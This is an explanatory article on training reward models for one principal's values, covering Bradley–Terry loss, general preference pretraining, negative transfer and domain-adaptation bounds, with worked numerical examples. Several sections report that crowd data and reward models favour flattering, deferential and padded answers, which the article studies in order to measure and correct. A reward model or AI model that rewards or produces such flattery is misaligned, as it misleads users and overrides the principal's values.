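# When general preference pretraining helps or harms a reward model for one principal's values

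## Reward models, general preferences and one principal's values

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores how good the response is in someone's judgement. Developers use reward models to train and steer language models, the text-producing systems behind chat assistants, because this takes far more judgements than people could supply by hand. Someone has to choose whose judgement the score represents. The principal is the person, group or organisation whose values a reward model is meant to represent, such as a company or a public body.

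A principal can rarely label enough examples to train a good reward model from scratch. Developers therefore often train the model first on general preferences pooled from many people (forum votes, crowd workers' labels), and then on the principal's own. The first step can greatly reduce the labelling the principal must do, but it can also leave the model with biases the principal does not share.

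### From a preference pair to a score

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main uses of a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model stays unchanged. It writes N responses, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Both uses favor high-scoring responses, so a small bias in the scores can become a regular pattern in what users read.

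People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to put a number on either. The training data therefore consist of preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state it, the chance that someone prefers response A to response B is

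P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(A) is the score of A for the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training on the pair raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the model had ranked them the wrong way round.

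The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. If the labels come from a crowd and 60% of voters choose A, the average loss on that pair is lowest when σ of the difference equals 0.6, which means a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The fitted scores therefore reflect how lopsided the vote was but carry no information about how much any voter cared. Often no single set of scores can reproduce every vote share. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit is then the closest approximation the Bradley–Terry form allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so common kinds of comparison count most.

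The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs, none of them used in training, in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. A score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5, which is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well. It also warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about format and little about subtle truthfulness.

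### Three stages of training

The full procedure has three stages. The first is language-model pretraining on a very large body of text, which produces the base model, sometimes after further training to follow instructions. Developers turn the base model into a reward model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The second stage is preference pretraining, in which the model trains on general preferences with the loss above. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this stage. In the third stage, target fine-tuning, the model continues training on the principal's own pairs, usually with the same loss.

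The middle stage is attractive mostly because so much data is available for it. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues took questions from the Stack Exchange forums, sampled two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and marked the higher-voted answer as preferred. This produced about 15 million pairs without paid annotators. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of competing AI models, had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, according to its chief executive (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*).

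Target preferences are much scarcer. Askell and colleagues consider fine-tuning sets of thousands to tens of thousands of examples. A single person usually provides fewer still. To imitate realistic conditions, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allowed only 50 labelled pairs for each new user of one dataset. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that such labels are also costly to collect. A principal with 1,000 pairs who uses the Stack Exchange set has 15,000 general pairs for each of their own.

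Pretraining a reward model on general preferences should help if people judge responses mostly by the same standards. Nearly everyone wants an answer that addresses the question and does not contradict itself. If the model can learn these shared standards from the crowd's votes, the principal's few labels can be used to train it on what is particular to the principal.

### An organisation that wants blunt answers

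For example, an organisation might advise maintenance crews on industrial equipment. It wants answers that are accurate and blunt, correct any wrong assumption in the first sentence, and contain no padding. Its staff have labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by these criteria. The general preference data available to it comes from a crowd that rewards length and deference (agreeing with the user or flattering them).

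Real crowds do favor longer and more deferential responses, though less than in the caricature. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses are on average only slightly longer than rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowd workers' labels from the AI company Anthropic, and by 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The difference was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

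Averages obscure the cases the organisation would care about. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin for the more agreeable response rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. Crowd preferences therefore differ between datasets, and they can favour agreement most strongly where a blunt adviser would object.

A reward model can also favour features such as length more strongly than the people who labelled its data. Early in the *WorldPM* training, Wang and colleagues found 82% accuracy on pairs where voters had chosen the longer answer but only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one, and the second figure rose slowly as training went on. The model had apparently learned to favour longer answers first and learned the exceptions later. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested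 finished reward models by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery. On average over five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36).

### Input shift, label disagreement and contested pairs

The crowd's data can differ from the organisation's in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

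Input shift means that the two datasets contain different prompts and responses. For example, many forum pairs are about programming, while the organisation's pairs are about valves and bearings. If the crowd and the organisation would prefer the same response in every pair, the datasets differ only in what they cover, which statisticians call covariate shift.

With label disagreement, the prompts and responses are the same but the preferences differ. Suppose a technician writes that a pipe joint looks sound and asks whether it is reasonable to skip the pressure test. One response says no in two sentences, explaining that a visual check cannot find a hairline leak and telling the technician to run the test. The other is three paragraphs long, praises the technician's experience, calls the plan understandable, and mentions near the end that a test might be worth considering. Say 60% of crowd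 voters pick the long response, while the organisation's staff pick the short one 90% of the time.

That is a contested pair: the principal prefers the response that the crowd majority rejects. Disagreement can be milder. On a pair where one answer gives the wrong torque value, perhaps 55% of voters and 98% of the organisation's engineers choose the correct answer. The crowd is then a noisy version of the expert, and enough votes will still favour the correct answer. On a contested pair, more votes only make the model more likely to favour the answer the principal rejects. In Bradley–Terry terms, the crowd's votes on the pressure-test question put the long response ahead by 0.41, whereas the organisation's labels imply that the short one should lead by log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20. Target fine-tuning therefore has to move the difference by 2.61, rather than the 2.20 needed if the two scores had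 started level.

Much of the theory of label disagreement, known as posterior drift, concerns only the milder kind. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, use crowdsourcing as an example and assume that source and target favour the same label on every input, though the source may be less reliable. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, makes an assumption that looks weaker, that the source's probability of a given label is a strictly increasing function of the target's. For preference pairs, the two assumptions are nearly equivalent. The order of a pair is arbitrary, and swapping it turns a probability q into 1 − q for both groups. An increasing function consistent with this swap cannot map a probability above one half to one below it. Contested pairs violate both assumptions, so guarantees that rely on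 either do not cover them.

### When borrowing makes things worse

Negative transfer is the case where using the source data gives higher error on the target than leaving it out. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made this exact with a quantity they call the negative transfer gap:

gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)).

A is the training algorithm, S the source data (here the general preferences), T the target data, and R the error on the target. The second term is the same algorithm's error without the source data. A positive gap means negative transfer.

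Isolating the effect of general preference pretraining requires using the same algorithm with and without it. If an engineer compares a small reward model that had preference pretraining with a large one that did not, the difference in error reflects both the pretraining and the size. The result also holds only for the algorithm tested, since one training recipe may discard the general preference data that does not fit the principal's values while another relies on it.

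The gap also depends on the amount of target data, and more of it can either increase or reduce the gap. With no target labels, the comparison model is barely better than guessing, so almost any source looks useful. When target labels are plentiful, the comparison model is good, and Wang and colleagues note that even a slightly different source could then hurt. But more target labels also make it easier for an algorithm to identify the regularities that the source and target data share. An organisation that gained from general preferences when it had 1,000 pairs of its own would therefore need to check whether they still help when it has 20,000.

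Since R is an average over the target's pairs, the gap can also hide a loss on some of them. The following numbers are invented, for a test set of 1,000 of the organisation's pairs, 200 of them contested:

| Training | Errors on 200 contested pairs | Errors on 800 other pairs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target pairs only | 80 | 220 | 30% |
| Preference pretraining, then target pairs | 120 | 140 | 26% |

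Preference pretraining helped overall, with a gap of −4 percentage points, but it hurt on the 200 contested pairs, where the gap is +20 points. An organisation that is building its own reward model because of those pairs would be wrong to find the overall figure reassuring.

Measuring any of this, including the gap, requires labelled target pairs held out for testing, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*. They use a bound on the target error to identify four things that can contribute to negative transfer: the distance between source and target, the algorithm, poor source data and poor target data. The last is easy to forget, but if the organisation's own staff disagree about what counts as blunt, leaving out the crowd's preferences will not fix that.

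### Two places an unwanted leaning can come from

A residual prior is a bias from an earlier training stage that still affects the scores after target fine-tuning. It can come from the general preference data or from the base model, and there are different kinds of evidence for each source.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the base model directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings, then had the models score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and friendship higher. Only the base model differed, so it must account for the difference in rankings. Mitigating that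 difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and in a further test with a third base model, Qwen, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap.

These reward models had only one stage of preference training. The experiment therefore shows that a base model's leaning can persist through training on preference data, but not how well a leaning learned from a crowd's preferences persists through later training on one principal's. A direct test would vary the general preferences while holding the base model and the target pairs fixed.

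Skipping preference pretraining would not give the organisation with 1,000 pairs a neutral starting point, because the base model's leanings would remain and the organisation has only about a hundredth of the labels that Christian and colleagues needed. Training on millions of general pairs might even dilute those leanings while replacing them with the crowd's. The negative transfer gap measures only the net effect of adding the general preferences. Both reward models in the comparison start from the same base model, so any leaning it passes on equally to both cancels out.

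## When borrowed preference data should help, according to transfer theory

An organisation can measure the negative transfer gap only after training two reward models, one with general preferences and one without. Learning theorists have asked how well they can predict the gap beforehand from the amount of general data, the amount of data from the principal, and how much the two kinds of data differ. Most of their theorems concern binary classifiers. A reward model fits that setting if each input is a preference pair and its class indicates which response is better.

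### An upper limit on the target error

Much later work starts from a result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let h be a rule for choosing the better response, such as picking whichever one a given reward model scores higher, and let H be the set of all rules the model could learn. With S for the general preferences and T for the target, and leaving out a sampling term that shrinks as data accumulate,

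ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the target error: how often h picks the response that the principal rejects.

The source error, ε_S(h), is the same quantity for the crowd's labels. It can be measured on held-out crowd votes, but a low value only means that the model has learned the crowd's preferences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, and therefore tests the reward models on pairs from other domains as well as on held-out pairs from the source.

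The divergence, d(S, T), measures input shift. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate on the crowd's pairs and at some rate on the principal's, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those rates for any two rules. It can be estimated without labels, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Such a classifier would easily separate programming questions from questions about valves, so the organisation's divergence is likely to be large.

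The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any single rule:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

The joint error is small only if a single rule could fit both the crowd's preferences and the principal's. Estimating it requires labels from the principal, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

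To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule that attains the minimum. On the principal's pairs, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring that disagreement on the crowd's pairs instead changes it by at most half the divergence. On the crowd's pairs, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound.

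### Identical prompts, opposite labels

Suppose the crowd and the organisation's staff label the same 1,000 pairs. Each group is perfectly consistent, but the two disagree on 200 pairs. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. Any rule is wrong by one group's labels on each of those 200 pairs, so λ is at least 0.2, and exactly 0.2 if the model can represent either group's choices. A reward model that reproduces the crowd's choices has zero source error, so the bound limits its target error to 20%, which is also its actual target error.

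A reward model that reproduces the staff's choices has a source error of 20%, so the bound is 40%, but its actual target error is zero. A high bound is therefore a reason to suspect harm but cannot prove it. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise states only that a large joint error leaves no guarantee that the source classifier will do well. Proving negative transfer would also require knowing how well the model would have done without the general preferences, which the bound does not include.

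The definition of λ implies a lower limit on target error. Any rule's source and target errors sum to at least λ, so ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h). When λ is large, a model that still fits the crowd closely must therefore do badly on the target. Fine-tuning weakens this limit because the model fits the crowd less well as it moves towards the principal's preferences.

Label noise also adds to λ, even when most people in both groups prefer the same response. On the pressure-test question, 60% of the crowd and 10% of the staff preferred the long response, so choosing the short one gives a joint error of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. On the torque question, 55% of the crowd and 98% of the engineers chose the correct answer, so choosing it gives 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47. The torque pair therefore adds about two thirds as much to λ as the pressure-test pair, where the majorities disagreed.

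Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) call the λ term very conservative and loose in many cases. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, they prove a variant that replaces λ with the average gap between the two sides' label probabilities. The gap is 0.50 for the pressure test, where extra votes hurt, and 0.43 for the torque value, where they help, so this bound does not separate the two cases either.

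*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) models each crowd member's reward as a shared part plus an individual part. If the principal also has the shared part, λ is small when that part determines the preferred option in most pairs and the labels are not very noisy.

### Why matching the inputs is not enough

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent source and target inputs similarly, then fitting a classifier on top. This cannot help when the two sides disagree about the same pair, because the network gives identical text the same representation and the same scores, whoever is judging.

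Alignment can even create disagreement between source and target labels. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source points lie between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the right half, and target points lie between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is correct for both. Shifting both intervals onto the stretch from 0 to 1 aligns them perfectly but makes their labels opposite at every point. Any rule's source and target errors then sum to 1, so a lower source error means a higher target error.

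They also prove a lower bound on the joint error of methods that align inputs, which applies when the overall share of each label differs between source and target. This bound doesn't help with preference data, because the order of a pair is arbitrary. "A is better" can therefore make up half the labels in both source and target, which makes the bound zero. The bound is also zero in the example on the line, even though the errors there sum to 1.

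In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner can achieve with labelled source data and only unlabelled target data. They found that success requires both similar inputs in the source and target and a single rule that does well on both. Knowing that any given input has the same correct label in both cannot replace either condition. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target isn't a safe fallback either, because it can greatly help on one task and do great damage on another that the learner cannot distinguish from the first using the available data.

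*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which closely spaced source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1, and the learner can only choose a cut-off, with label 1 to its left. No point has two labels, the source and target inputs are almost indistinguishable, and each set has a cut-off that labels it perfectly. Yet the best rule for the source gets nearly every target point wrong. Something similar could happen to a reward model that cannot tell a casual question from a safety check. The crowd and the staff might agree about every pair if they both saw it, but the model would still have to treat them as disagreeing.

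These theorems do not apply to an organisation with 1,000 labelled pairs of its own, which instead has to decide how heavily to weight those pairs.

### How much weight the target pairs should get

Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted mix of the two errors on the training data:

α · (error on target pairs) + (1 − α) · (error on general pairs).

The weight on the principal's labels, α, ranges from 0, where only the crowd's labels count, to 1, where only the principal's do. Pooling all the pairs without reweighting them makes α equal to the principal's share of the pairs. With 1,000 pairs from the principal and 15 million from the crowd, that share is 1/15,001, so the principal's labels would hardly count.

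The theorem limits how much worse the trained rule can be than the best rule in H for the target. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(D · (α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S)) + (1 − α) · A, where A = ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here n_T and n_S are the numbers of target and general pairs, and D is the VC dimension of H, which measures how complex its rules are. For linear rules, D is roughly the number of features. The square-root term is the error from having limited data, and it is large when α puts most of the weight on a small target set. The other term is the error from learning from the wrong judges, and adding general pairs does not reduce it.

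Once n_T reaches D/A², the α that minimises this expression is 1, and even an infinite supply of general pairs is not worth using. Below that threshold, the best α is close to 1 when general pairs are few and falls towards 0 as they accumulate. Doubling the mismatch A cuts the threshold to a quarter. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with D = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which puts the threshold at about 3,130 target examples. With the same values, 1,000 target pairs and 15 million general ones, their formula gives an α of about 0.006, which still counts each target pair about 85 times as much as a general one.

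They tested the idea by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. The curves of test error against α had roughly the predicted shape, the best α rose with more target data, and the α that minimised the bound also gave low test error. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing, so the bound's actual values meant little. A large neural network has a far greater D than these linear classifiers, so for reward models the formula is more useful for working out which way to move α than for any number it gives.

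Another advantage of the review experiment was that one rule could serve all products, because "excellent" is praise in any kind of review. Ben-David and colleagues therefore left λ out of the calculation as negligible. The organisation lacks this advantage because the crowd rewards deference and the principal penalises it, so the same feature should count in opposite directions for the two.

Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, show that weighting the source and target by sample size is right if the mismatch between them is small, but under a severe mismatch its guarantee is worse than that of training on the target alone. They suggest estimating the mismatch from the data and pooling only if it is below the error expected from the target pairs alone, which is proportional to √(D/n_T), and otherwise dropping the source. Up to constant factors, this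 rule does no worse than target-only training.

### When the crowd is only less reliable

The bounds above hold for any source and target, which is why they are so pessimistic about a crowd that is merely noisy. Cai and Wei get a much more favourable result by assuming more. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for the probabilities that the crowd and the principal prefer response A in pair x. Two conditions must hold for every pair:

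(p_S(x) − ½)(p_T(x) − ½) ≥ 0,

|p_S(x) − ½| ≥ C · |p_T(x) − ½|^γ.

The first inequality requires the crowd and the principal to lean the same way, unless at least one of them is undecided. The second requires the crowd to be reasonably decisive wherever the principal is. A smaller exponent γ means a more informative crowd. On the torque question, the crowd is 0.05 away from an even split and the engineers are 0.48 away, so with C = 1 the second inequality requires a γ of at least about 4.

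Cai and Wei then derive the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method can be guaranteed to reduce its error in the worst case these assumptions allow. For the error in excess of the best possible rule, it is proportional to

(n_S^ρ + n_T)^(−β(1 + a)/(2β + k)), where ρ = (2β + k)/(2γβ + k).

The number of features is k, β (at most 1) measures how smoothly the principal's preferences vary with them, and a is larger when fewer pairs are close calls for the principal. The sum in the first bracket matters most. In it, n_S general pairs count as much as n_S^ρ target pairs. With k = 4 and β = 1, 15 million general pairs are worth 15 million target pairs if γ = 1, about 240,000 if γ = 2 and about 3,900 if γ = 4. If γ is below 1, a crowd label is worth more than a principal's label, which can happen when the crowd is decisive about pairs that the principal finds close.

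These figures are orders of magnitude, since the rate omits constants. The rate is also extremely slow when there are many features. With k = 100, β = 1 and a = 0, the exponent is −1/102, so doubling the data would cut the error by less than 1%. The formula therefore cannot be used to estimate how many labels a reward model needs. It does show that a crowd that leans the right way can be useful even when it is very unreliable. Even with no target labels, the error above the best possible goes to zero as votes accumulate.

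Whether borrowed data helps depends on the first inequality. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020), which extends the analysis, points out that this inequality makes the best classifier for the source essentially the same as the best one for the target. Contested pairs violate it. On the pressure-test question, for example, the product is (0.4 − 0.5)(0.9 − 0.5) = −0.04, and a model that follows the crowd disagrees with the staff's labels 90% of the time, when 10% was achievable. If a fifth of the organisation's pairs were like this, a model that learned the crowd's preferences perfectly would still have an excess error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percentage points, however many votes were added.

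A method designed for this setting can fail badly outside it. The adaptive classifier of Cai and Wei classifies a new case by its nearest neighbours in both datasets. If the two groups of neighbours favour opposite answers, it follows the group with the stronger signal, which is the number of neighbours times the squared distance of their average from ½. Around the pressure-test question, each crowd neighbour contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each staff neighbour 0.4² = 0.16, so the classifier follows the crowd when there are more than 16 crowd neighbours for each staff neighbour. That is the right decision if the two sides never truly disagree and the staff's labels were a fluke, but on a contested pair it replaces the principal's preference with the crowd's.

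### A worked example with 100 features

Suppose a reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of 100 features. This model is simple enough to calculate the whole trade-off. For a pair of responses A and B, let x be the features of A minus those of B, and assume these 100 differences are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The principal's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with weights w_T, so the principal prefers A with probability σ(w_T · x). The crowd's choices follow the same model with weights w_S, and there are so many votes that w_S is known exactly. The error of an estimate w is the average squared difference between the score gaps it predicts and the true ones. Under these assumptions, it equals the squared distance |w − w_T|².

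If the model is trained only on target pairs, each label provides information p(1 − p) about each weight, where p is the probability of the preferred choice. When score differences are small, p is close to ½, so p(1 − p) is close to ¼. The variance of each estimated weight after n pairs is then about 4/n, and the total over all 100 weights is about 400/n.

Using only the crowd's data gives an error of |w_S − w_T|², the squared gap between crowd and principal. This error is set to 1 here and does not depend on n.

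These two options break even when 400/n = 1, so n = 400. In general, the break-even n is four times the number of features divided by the squared gap.

*A mix.* Take α times the target estimate plus (1 − α) times the crowd's weights. The target estimate is right on average, so its error and the crowd's gap do not interact, and the total is

α² · 400/n + (1 − α)² · 1.

This is lowest at α = n/(n + 400), where it equals 400/(n + 400). At that α, the crowd's preferences help as much as 400 additional target pairs would.

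| Target pairs | Target only | Crowd only | Best mix (with its α) | Half-and-half mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 (0.20) | 1.25 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (0.50) | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.286 (0.71) | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 (0.91) | 0.275 |

With 100 target pairs, the crowd's preferences help a great deal. With 4,000, the best mix barely improves on training with the target pairs alone. The half-and-half mix starts to do harm at 1,200 pairs, and by 4,000 its error is nearly three times that of training on the target pairs alone, which is negative transfer. The crowd's preferences are the same in every row, so whether they help depends on how many labels the principal has and whether α rises enough as that number grows.

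The break-even formula resembles the threshold D/A² of Ben-David and colleagues, since both divide complexity by a squared mismatch. But above the threshold, their bound gives the crowd data no weight, while the best mix here always includes a little of it. This is because the mismatch term in their bound is proportional to the crowd's weight, 1 − α, whereas in squared error it is proportional to (1 − α)², which is negligible when 1 − α is small.

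Several of the assumptions affect these results. The 400/n formula is a large-sample approximation, and 100 pairs with 100 features is not a large sample. A linear score can fit any 100 such labels perfectly, so the ordinary logistic fit has no finite solution, and a real target-only model would need some constraint on its weights. The 4 in the table is therefore only nominal. The small-score approximation is also somewhat optimistic. If the principal's score differences have a standard deviation of 1, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.21, and the break-even point rises from 400 to about 480. The best α also depends on the squared gap, which the organisation does not know.

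Squared error in the scores is also a poor measure of whether the crowd ranks responses as the principal would. Let w_T have length 1. If the crowd's weights are exactly double the principal's, the squared gap is 1 but there are no contested pairs, because the crowd has the same preferences, only stronger. If the crowd's weights also have length 1 but point 60 degrees away, the squared gap is again 1, and for normally distributed features a third of all pairs are contested. The crowd is still useful for ranking in this second case, since it orders two thirds of the pairs as the principal would, but its squared error is the same as that of giving every response a score of zero.

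### Disagreement about a few features

The example spreads the principal's uncertainty over all 100 weights. An organisation that shares the crowd's standards except on length and deference has an easier problem. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*. They drop the requirement that both sides lean the same way and assume instead that

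logit p_T(x) = logit p_S(x) + b · t(x),

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), t(x) is a short list of features and b holds the corrections to their weights. In the Bradley–Terry model the logit is the score difference, so this amounts to adding a small correction to the crowd's reward model. Their method first fits the source data, then keeps that model fixed and estimates b from the target data by logistic regression. Apart from the error in the source model, the remaining error depends on the number of corrected features and hardly at all on the complexity of the crowd's preferences.

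In the worked example, if the whole gap of 1 lay in two known features, estimating corrections for just those features would give an error of about 4 × 2/n. With 100 pairs, that is 0.08, a tenth of the best mix's error. The error doesn't depend on how many contested pairs the two features produce.

Correcting the source scores requires knowing which features to correct. The source data must also cover the kinds of input found in the target, a condition that Maity and colleagues state explicitly. For example, forum votes that never touch on pressure testing provide no reliable score to correct.

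### From pooled training to two stages

The method of Maity and colleagues works in two steps, like preference pretraining followed by target fine-tuning. The α-weighted bound instead describes a single training run on both datasets, with α chosen in advance. In sequential training, nobody sets α. The crowd's labels determine where fine-tuning starts, and their remaining influence depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and what gradient descent preserves from its starting point, which a later section covers.

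Fine-tuning and mixing agree exactly in one case. Suppose fine-tuning in the worked example minimises the summed loss on the target pairs plus a penalty of (τ/2)|w − w_S|² for moving away from the crowd's weights. The result is the mix with α = n/(n + 4τ), and the best penalty is τ = 100 for any number of target pairs. A fixed penalty therefore gives the principal more weight as labels accumulate, while a fixed half-and-half mix does not. Ben-David and colleagues mention related work by Li and Bilmes, who analyse a target model whose prior is centred on the source.

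Their basic bound, without α, holds for every rule in H regardless of how it was trained, so it also applies to a fine-tuned model. But fine-tuning on contested pairs raises the source error, which loosens the bound even as the model improves.

The example also holds the features fixed, while preference pretraining changes which features a neural network can detect. A crowd that rewards padding may still teach the model to recognise padding, and the principal's labels would then only have to reverse its effect on the score. The general bounds count this only as disagreement, so they may overstate the harm. They may also miss some harm. The example assumes that the target pairs carry information about every weight. If the two responses in each of the organisation's 1,000 pairs are equally flattering, those pairs give fine-tuning no direct reason to change the crowd's weight on flattery, and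 more pairs of the same kind would not help.

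## Measuring how far the crowd and the principal agree

Before training anything, the principal can estimate how often it and the crowd prefer different responses. It takes a few hundred of the pairs its staff have labelled, scores both responses in each pair with an existing reward model trained on general preferences, and counts the pairs in which the response its staff rejected scores higher.

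The reward model is only a stand-in for the crowd, because it makes mistakes of its own. Actual votes would be better, but many datasets have only one annotator per prompt, including HH-RLHF and PRISM, a set of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced an exception, Community Alignment, in which 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each.

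### Counting and sorting the disagreements

Suppose the general reward model disagrees with the staff on 30 of 200 pairs. That is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 pairs. It is usually more useful to find out where the disagreements lie, by sorting the pairs by topic and by how the two responses differ. These numbers are invented:

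| The two responses differ in | Pairs | Disagreements | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 | 15 | 17% (10–26%) |
| Deference | 40 | 14 | 35% (22–50%) |
| Refusal (one declines to answer) | 12 | 1 | 8% (1–35%) |
| None of these | 80 | 8 | 10% (5–19%) |

The rows add up to more than 200 pairs because 22 pairs differ in both length and deference. Those 22 contain 8 disagreements. The other 68 pairs in the length row contain 7, or 10%, the same rate as in pairs that differ in none of these features. Deference therefore seems to be the problem, and the length row seems to have a higher rate mostly because it includes pairs that also differ in deference.

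Twelve pairs are too few to conclude anything about refusals. Even if none of them shows a disagreement, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 22%. About 60 pairs without a disagreement would lower that limit to 5%, which matters for topics like pressure testing, where a few wrong preferences could be dangerous. Political content needs its own row if the principal's users ask about it.

The direction of the disagreements is informative too. Suppose the general model chose the more deferential response in 12 of the 14 deference disagreements. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. An organisation that checks twenty topics and features should expect one or two to look unusual by chance, so it should retest any that do on fresh pairs.

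A random sample of pairs gives the overall rate of agreement but may contain few pairs that differ in the disputed feature. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a related problem in training. In its experiments, a language model picked whichever response to a PRISM prompt was closer to a particular cultural value. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, they were too alike for standard training methods to learn these preferences well. The organisation may therefore have to write some pairs itself, each with one blunt and one deferential answer to the same question, and report them separately from the random sample.

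### How much of the disagreement is noise

People do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to real questions they had asked. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the 68% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

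The principal should therefore relabel a random subset of its pairs. Suppose each label differs from the principal's settled preference with probability e, independently each time. Two rounds of labelling then differ on a share 2e(1 − e) of pairs. If staff change their choice on 18 of 100 pairs, e is 10%, and a reward model that predicted every settled preference correctly would still disagree with 10% of the labels. The principal should compare the observed disagreement with this 10%, rather than with the 18% that changed.

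If the general model departs from the settled preference on a share c of pairs, the expected disagreement is

e + c(1 − 2e).

If e is 10% and the observed disagreement rate is 15%, c is about 6%, or 12 to 13 of the 200 pairs. Roughly 19 of the 30 disagreements would then be labelling slips. The 10% to 20% interval for the observed rate puts c between zero and 12.5%, before counting the uncertainty in e.

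Staff can also relabel the 30 disputed pairs to see which disagreements persist. But if they correct only those labels, the recomputed disagreement rate can only fall, because any labeling mistakes that happened to agree with the model stay uncorrected.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 72.8% accuracy for its own reward model on clear preferences and describes this as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. But by the same arithmetic, a perfect model could reach about 85% if the slips are independent.

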